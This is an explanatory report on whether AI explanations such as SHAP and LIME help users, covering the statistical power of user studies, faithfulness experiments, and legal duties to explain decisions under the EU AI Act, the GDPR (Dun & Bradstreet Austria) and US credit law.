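A study may fail to detect a benefit because it was too small. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants got 37.0% of questions right alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing its explanation. The published test statistics imply that there were about 27 participants. That was enough to detect the large gain from the answer, but the study could easily have missed an explanation helping or hurting by a few percentage points.

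A study's statistical power is the chance that it will detect an effect of a given size, if the effect exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%, which takes about 16/d² people per group in an experiment that compares two separate groups, where d is the standardised effect. Detecting an effect of 0.5 takes about 63 people per group, and detecting Haag's average gain of 0.09 takes over 1,900. A study with 50 people per group would detect an effect that small only about 7% of the time, barely more often than it would report an effect that didn't exist. Most single studies of explanations therefore can't show whether the average benefit is present in their setting.

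The number of participants needed also depends on the task. *OpenHEXAI* (2024), which describes software for running such studies, estimated from its own results that comparing six displays would take 154 participants for a dataset of German credit applications and 22,395 for another dataset, RCDV. Recruiting 22,395 people to choose a display is impractical. The estimates depend on the differences observed in the study, so part of the gap may be because the displays happened to produce very similar results on RCDV.

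A very large sample creates the opposite problem. As *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (2023) points out, it can make an effect statistically significant even when the effect is too small to matter in practice. Researchers can avoid both problems by deciding in advance on the smallest effect that would matter, called the margin, and testing against that instead of zero. An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out both a gain and a loss larger than the margin, which they do if the whole 90% confidence interval lies between a loss and a gain of that size. A non-inferiority test checks only whether the data rule out a loss larger than the margin.

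Suppose a developer decides that a change in accuracy of less than five points doesn't matter. For lay people judging moles, the effect of adding a heat map had a 95% interval from about −3 to +4 points. This is within the margin, so the developer can conclude that the map makes no important difference to accuracy. SHAP's interval in the Vienna study ran from about −4 to +8, and the true interval was probably wider. At best, this rules out a loss of more than five points, but not a useful gain, so the developer can't conclude the same about SHAP, even though neither result was significant.

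If a precise study finds that an explanation makes no difference, a developer has good reason to omit it. Explanations take time to read, as SHAP did for the fraud analysts, and may make people more confident without making them more accurate. When the study is imprecise, the advice depends on whether the developer requires evidence of benefit before showing an explanation or evidence of harm before withholding it. People can agree on every figure and still disagree about which rule to use, so a developer who requires evidence of benefit should present that rule as a judgement about risk, not as a finding.

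Some explanations may help only certain users, which would justify showing them to those users alone. To establish this, researchers have to compare the groups' gains directly, not just check whether each gain is statistically significant. In the 2025 melanoma study, for example, only the dermatologists tested online gained significantly, but those tested in person gained nearly as much. Detecting a difference between two groups' gains requires about four times as many participants as detecting an average gain of the same size, and few studies of explanations are large enough.

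Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies of people's tendency to over-rely on automated advice. They conclude that explanations may make a system more acceptable but are often not enough to improve decisions. They also warn that explanations can reinforce misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who know little about AI. Results from specialists may therefore not apply to novices, which is a reason to test novices separately.

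### What laboratory scores can replace

Automated tests of explanations are much cheaper than user studies, so it would be useful if high faithfulness scores meant that people understood a model better. Earlier experiments compared methods that differed in appearance as well as faithfulness. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) changed only how accurate the explanation was.

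The researchers showed 200 online participants, all with a university degree, jagged curves that a supposed AI had sorted into two classes. Each curve contained an added peak or valley, which determined its class but looked much like the random ups and downs around it. A heat map highlighted where to look. Participants predicted the AI's answer for 20 curves with feedback, then for 20 more without it. For some groups, the researchers shifted the highlighted region sideways so that it covered only part of the correct region. They knew exactly how accurate each map was because there was no real AI.

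| Share of the true region covered | Correct predictions | Named the right pattern | Said they understood the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 | 59% |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 | – |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 | 40% |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 | 37% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The researchers set a margin of ten percentage points, or two of the 20 test curves. Accuracy was clearly lower with 70% and 55% coverage than with full coverage. With 85% coverage, it was 6.6 points lower than with full coverage, with an interval from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. Baer and colleagues rightly call this result inconclusive, because the data are compatible with both a loss larger than the margin and no loss at all.

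The researchers found no meaningful difference in accuracy between 70% and 55% coverage, and take this as a sign of a threshold below which further errors do no more damage. The evidence for a threshold is weak, because people with 70% coverage were already within five points of guessing and their accuracy had almost no room to fall. At higher coverage levels, accuracy had dropped by similar amounts at each step, which fits a steady decline just as well.

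Whatever the threshold, a low score can be a good reason to reject an explanation for users, but a high score doesn't show that people will learn from it. Maps that covered 70% of the right region taught people almost nothing, though that score might look respectable in a laboratory test. Even with perfect maps, 28 of the 51 people who saw them got fewer than 80% of the test curves right. As in the experiments by Colin and colleagues, knowing which region the AI used didn't tell people what it was detecting there. Ratings couldn't make up for this, because they were related to accuracy only when the maps were fully correct.

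Before researchers test an explanation on people, another kind of calculation can show whether there is anything to gain. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) first define the decision by what the person can do, what might be true, and how good or bad each combination would be. They then imagine an ideal decision-maker who knows how every piece of information relates to the truth and always makes the best choice.

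This ideal decision-maker gains nothing from an explanation. LIME or SHAP calculates its scores from the input and the model, so they contain no information about the case that isn't already in the input and the prediction. An explanation can help only people who fail to make full use of what is in front of them. Guo and colleagues measure the room for improvement in three ways:

- The theoretic value is how much better the ideal decision-maker does with the details of each case than without them. It is the most that any explanation could help someone who otherwise did no better than the best fixed choice.
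- The human-complementary value is the part of this that people's own decisions don't already capture.
- The behavioural value is the change in results when real people see the explanation.

In an invented example, half of a set of reviews are fake, so always giving the same answer is right 50% of the time. The best possible use of the text is right 90% of the time, so the theoretic value is 40 points. If the ideal decision-maker could reach 60% from people's unaided judgements alone, the human-complementary value is 30 points. If showing explanations then raises people's accuracy by 10 points, that gain is a third of the human-complementary value.

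Guo and colleagues used this method to reanalyse two earlier experiments. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Their unaided judgements captured little of the information in the text, so they had plenty of room to improve. Highlighting the words LIME chose raised accuracy by 10 points (interval 7 to 13), and showing similar reviews raised it by 8. But highlighting random words raised it by 7 (3 to 10), so most of LIME's benefit may not have depended on which words it chose. Perhaps any highlighting made people read more carefully, an effect that a faithfulness score could not have predicted.

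In the other experiment, people judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive. The explanations contained almost nothing useful that people hadn't already taken from the text, and none of the four kinds changed accuracy by more than two points. Guo and colleagues say their method would have predicted this. That is plausible, but they made the calculation after the results were known, and two experiments are a small test.

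They also disagree with Fok's argument that explanations must let people verify the AI's answer. A warning that a model is unreliable on a certain kind of case doesn't let a doctor verify the answer for a particular patient, but it may lead the doctor to rely on what the patient has said. This is a fair objection to a strict version of Fok's rule. It does little to justify showing lists of highlighted words, though, since they rarely indicate when the model is unreliable.

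The calculation requires labelled cases and a record of what people decide without explanations, which a hospital or retailer may already have. It is harder with texts and images because almost every one is unique. Guo and colleagues group similar cases to deal with this, so the estimated room for improvement depends on how well the groups preserve the details that matter. A small estimate would be a good reason to skip the user study. If the estimate is large, the study is worth running, but the explanations still might not help, because people may fail to use even informative ones.

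### How few explanations anyone tests on people

Developers who want to base a decision on evidence from people have few studies to draw on. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in a large database. Of these, 253 used terms such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment" in their titles or abstracts. They read those 253 and found that 128, or 0.7% of the total, had tested explanations on people.

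The true share is almost certainly higher. The search didn't include the term "user study", the most common name for such an experiment, and it would have missed papers that mentioned participants only in the main text. Suh and colleagues point out that even a tenfold error would raise the share only to 7%. They also cite a survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, in which only one in five had tested explanations with users.

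Existing tests are often poorly suited to the advice people want to draw from them. Of the 128 papers, 13 didn't report how many people took part, and many used students although the intended users were doctors, pilots or security experts. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) found 22 studies that measured whether people followed AI advice when it was right and rejected it when it was wrong. Twenty of these studies tested novices, and seven used a simulated AI whose mistakes may not resemble those of a real one.

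## Legal duties to explain decisions to the people affected

A developer who finds no evidence that an explanation helps users can leave it out, but a company that refuses someone credit often can't, because EU and US law entitle the applicant to reasons. Most applicants are untrained users, and Schoenegger and colleagues would not show LIME or SHAP in their current form to such users. The legal duty conflicts with their position less than it seems to, because none of these laws requires a feature attribution.

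### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act places its main duties on "high-risk" systems, which it defines through two annexes. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including employment, education and credit assessment, and Annex I covers products already subject to safety law, such as medical devices (National Law Review, 2026).

*Article 13*, on the European Commission's site, concerns deployers, the organisations that use a system. Deployers must be able to interpret the system's output, and its instructions must state how accurate the system is and what could reduce its accuracy. The instructions must also describe any features that help explain the output, but only "where applicable", so a supplier could probably comply without SHAP. The accuracy figures may be more useful than such features, since a deployer needs the figures to judge whether showing an explanation would do more good than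 harm.

*Article 14*, on the same site, concerns the people who oversee the system. It requires the system to be supplied in a form that lets them understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, override it and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a system's output. These aims can conflict, because an explanation meant to help people interpret the output can increase over-reliance. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) treats the provision as an attempt to "de-bias" human oversight. Awareness is a weak requirement, because staff can know about the bias and still accept as many wrong answers as before.

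*Article 86* of the EU AI Act gives people the right to ask a deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of a decision that has legal or similarly serious effects on them, if they consider those effects harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision, but doesn't have to give an account of the model's calculations. The right covers Annex III systems, except those for critical infrastructure. It applies even if an employee made the final decision, as long as they based it on the system's output.

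BEUC, the European consumer organisation, campaigned for the right to an explanation. Its paper *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions. The Austrian Social Ministry similarly says in a manual for businesses that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or take legal action.

### Which duties apply at the end of 2026

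Articles 13 and 14 do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems.

Article 86 formally took effect on 2 August 2026 because the regulation did not postpone it. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the regulation did postpone Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk. A question-and-answer document on the original proposal, published by the Council of the EU, implies that no system counts as high-risk until Article 6 applies, so nobody could use Article 86 before December 2027. A claimant might reply that Annex III already names the high-risk uses, and no court has to follow a document about a draft. Still, a person refused credit today would be unwise to rely on Article 86.

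If a high-risk system is already in use when the postponed rules take effect, the Act will cover it only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A bank that installs a credit model in November 2027 and does not significantly change its design might therefore never have to give anyone an Article 86 explanation.

A duty to train staff already applies, but lawmakers weakened it in 2026. Organisations must now support their staff's AI literacy but need not guarantee any particular level, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). Employees who read explanations at work may therefore still be untrained users.

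| Rule | Who receives the information | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law, Article 15(1)(h) | People subject to fully automated decisions | Applies |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Organisations using the system | Postponed to 2027 and 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Staff overseeing the system | Postponed to 2027 and 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | People affected by a decision | Formally applies, probably without effect until December 2027 |
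| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Applicants refused credit | Applies, but the regulator has withdrawn its guidance on algorithms |

### The refused phone contract

The first rule in the table comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice interpreted that phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

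A mobile operator refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that she could not afford it. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency went to court, claiming that trade secrets protected it from disclosing more. It had given CK a score, which showed that her credit standing was very good despite the refusal, and had stated that certain social and demographic data had received "equal weighting".

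An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough, but the agency disclosed nothing further and the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling. CK then asked another court to enforce it. That court's expert concluded that she needed at least the following:

- the personal data used, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value the formula gave her for each factor
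- the ranges within which different data received the same value

The expert also wanted the agency to list scores produced by the same formula in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the information.

The Court of Justice held that CK had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The right exists mainly to let people express their view of a decision and contest it, so they must be able to understand which of their data the system used and how. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a company can't simply send a complex formula or describe every step of the calculation. It must give an explanation even if its system is complicated. The Court said that for a credit profile like CK's, it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

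The agency must also explain why the actual assessment differed from the favourable score it gave CK. If a company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

### Would a list of SHAP scores be enough?

The Vienna court had asked whether companies must disclose each input's influence on the rating, which SHAP is meant to measure. The Court of Justice didn't mention SHAP in its judgment and answered with the general standard above.

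A list of SHAP scores would meet part of that standard, because it identifies data that the model used and is shorter than a formula. The scores can also be exact if the model adds up points for each factor. Each factor then changes the total by the same amount regardless of the order in which factors are added, so its Shapley value is the applicant's points for that factor minus the average applicant's. If an address earns 12 points and the average is 20, the Shapley value is −8.

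But if factors interact, the same list can describe quite different rules. Suppose a lender checks for savings and a clean payment record, which are equally common among applicants, and accepts 75% of applicants overall. It refuses someone who has neither. The two SHAP scores must add up to the drop from 75% to zero, and since the factors play identical roles, each gets −37.5 points, whether the lender requires both or accepts people with either one. Savings alone would have got the applicant accepted under the second rule but not the first. The applicant can't tell from the scores whether savings alone would have changed the decision, although the Court said that this kind of information might be sufficient.

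The explanation must also describe what the company "actually applied". In the Vienna experiments, LIME's lists for the same document changed from run to run, so a company would struggle to present any one of them as a description of what it applied. An exact method is safer, but people may still not understand its output. Kaur and colleagues found that even people with machine learning experience could rarely say accurately what the scores on charts of such output meant.

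A list of SHAP scores alone would probably not satisfy a legal duty to explain a decision, at least for a model with interactions between features. A company could still use SHAP internally to decide which facts to test and then mention in its explanation.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

For decades, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, have required US lenders that refuse an application to tell the applicant the specific reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB, 2022) confirmed that this applies to decisions made with complex algorithms. Its guidance gave lenders no exemption even if their model was too opaque for them to identify the reasons (summarised by the law firm Greenberg Traurig in *CFPB Circular 2022-03*, 2022).

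The circular also noted in a footnote that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders who rely on them must be able to validate the approximation, which may be impossible with less interpretable models. This comes close to requiring lenders to test the faithfulness of each reason they give. In a second circular, the CFPB (2023) said that lenders may not choose reasons from its sample checklist when those reasons do not accurately describe why they refused the application.

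The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025 (*Withdrawn Guidance*). It withdrew 67 documents that day, so this was not a specific finding that the advice on explanations was wrong. The withdrawal also did not change the Act itself, and a lender that hasn't checked its explanation method can hardly be confident that its reasons are accurate. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) advises lawyers on how to keep using the withdrawn documents in consumer cases.

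For traditional points-based credit scores, the official commentary on Regulation B has long accepted as reasons the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average. These factors also have the most negative Shapley values, so SHAP suits this kind of score well, but a lender could read the same reasons off the points table without it. Lenders need SHAP for more complicated models, where SHAP values are harder to validate.

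### Contesting a decision, changing it or judging the model

A refused applicant might want to contest the decision, change their situation so that the next application succeeds, or judge whether the model is right about them. Each purpose requires different information and a different test of whether the explanation helps.

| Purpose | What the person needs | What an experiment should count |
|---|---|---|
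| Contest the decision | The data used, the real reasons and the role of staff | Errors found, and justified and unjustified complaints |
| Change the situation | Realistic changes that would lead to acceptance | People who make a change and are then accepted |
| Judge whether the model is right | Signs that distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones | Right and wrong answers accepted |

The experiments with moles, fraud and exam problems tested the last of these. Forward simulation tests none of the three. *Rules or Weights?* came closest to testing whether people could change their situation, because its participants edited an input to try to change the prediction. But editing a number on a screen is much easier than paying off a debt, which can take years. None of these experiments asked people to find a mistake in their own records or appeal against a refusal. Their results therefore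 can't establish whether explanations serve the purpose the Court of Justice considers most important.

Explanations may help applicants contest decisions, even if they know nothing about SHAP, because they know their own lives better than the lender does. If a lender gives two missed payments in March as the reason for a refusal, the applicant can check this against a bank statement. However, the applicant can't check whether the missed payments caused the refusal. A believable reason might also persuade someone to drop a justified complaint, so an experiment on contesting should count those cases too.

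CK's case also shows why the purposes of an explanation need separating. She could not change her date of birth, so learning that an older person would have been accepted would not have helped her get a contract, but it might have given her grounds to contest the refusal.

### What a company can tell people instead

A lender could begin by listing the data it used and their sources, so that the applicant can correct mistakes. It could then describe what the software did, what staff did and how to appeal. Before the lender gives reasons for the decision, it needs to test them. It can replace one item at a time with a realistic alternative, rerun the model and see whether the result changes. If no single change is enough, as when an applicant needs both savings and a clean record, the lender has to test combinations. With twenty items and one alternative for each, there are only 190 pairs to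 test, which takes a computer little time.

The resulting explanation could be "We would have accepted your application if your debts had been €2,000 lower." This is true of the model on the day of the decision, but it doesn't guarantee approval later, because the lender may replace the model before the applicant pays off the debt. Other changes might also have been enough, and a lender that reports only one could leave out an easier option or a reason it would prefer not to discuss. Reporting a few of them would reduce this problem.

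If the lender can't give an explanation that is both accurate and short, it may need a simpler model, such as a points table. Neither the Court of Justice nor the withdrawn CFPB guidance accepted complexity as an excuse. The lender should also keep the model and technical records, since the GDPR lets data protection authorities demand all the information they need for their work. Their experts could then rerun the model, which the applicant can't do.

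Schools that rely on text detectors would find it hard to give accused students a useful explanation. It isn't yet clear whether Article 86 will cover these detectors, and the Commission has until August 2027 to publish guidelines on which systems are high-risk. If Article 86 does cover them, a school could easily describe the detector's role, but highlighted sentences would give the student little to contest. A school that has only the detector's score has good reason not to accuse a student, because it can't explain the accusation properly.
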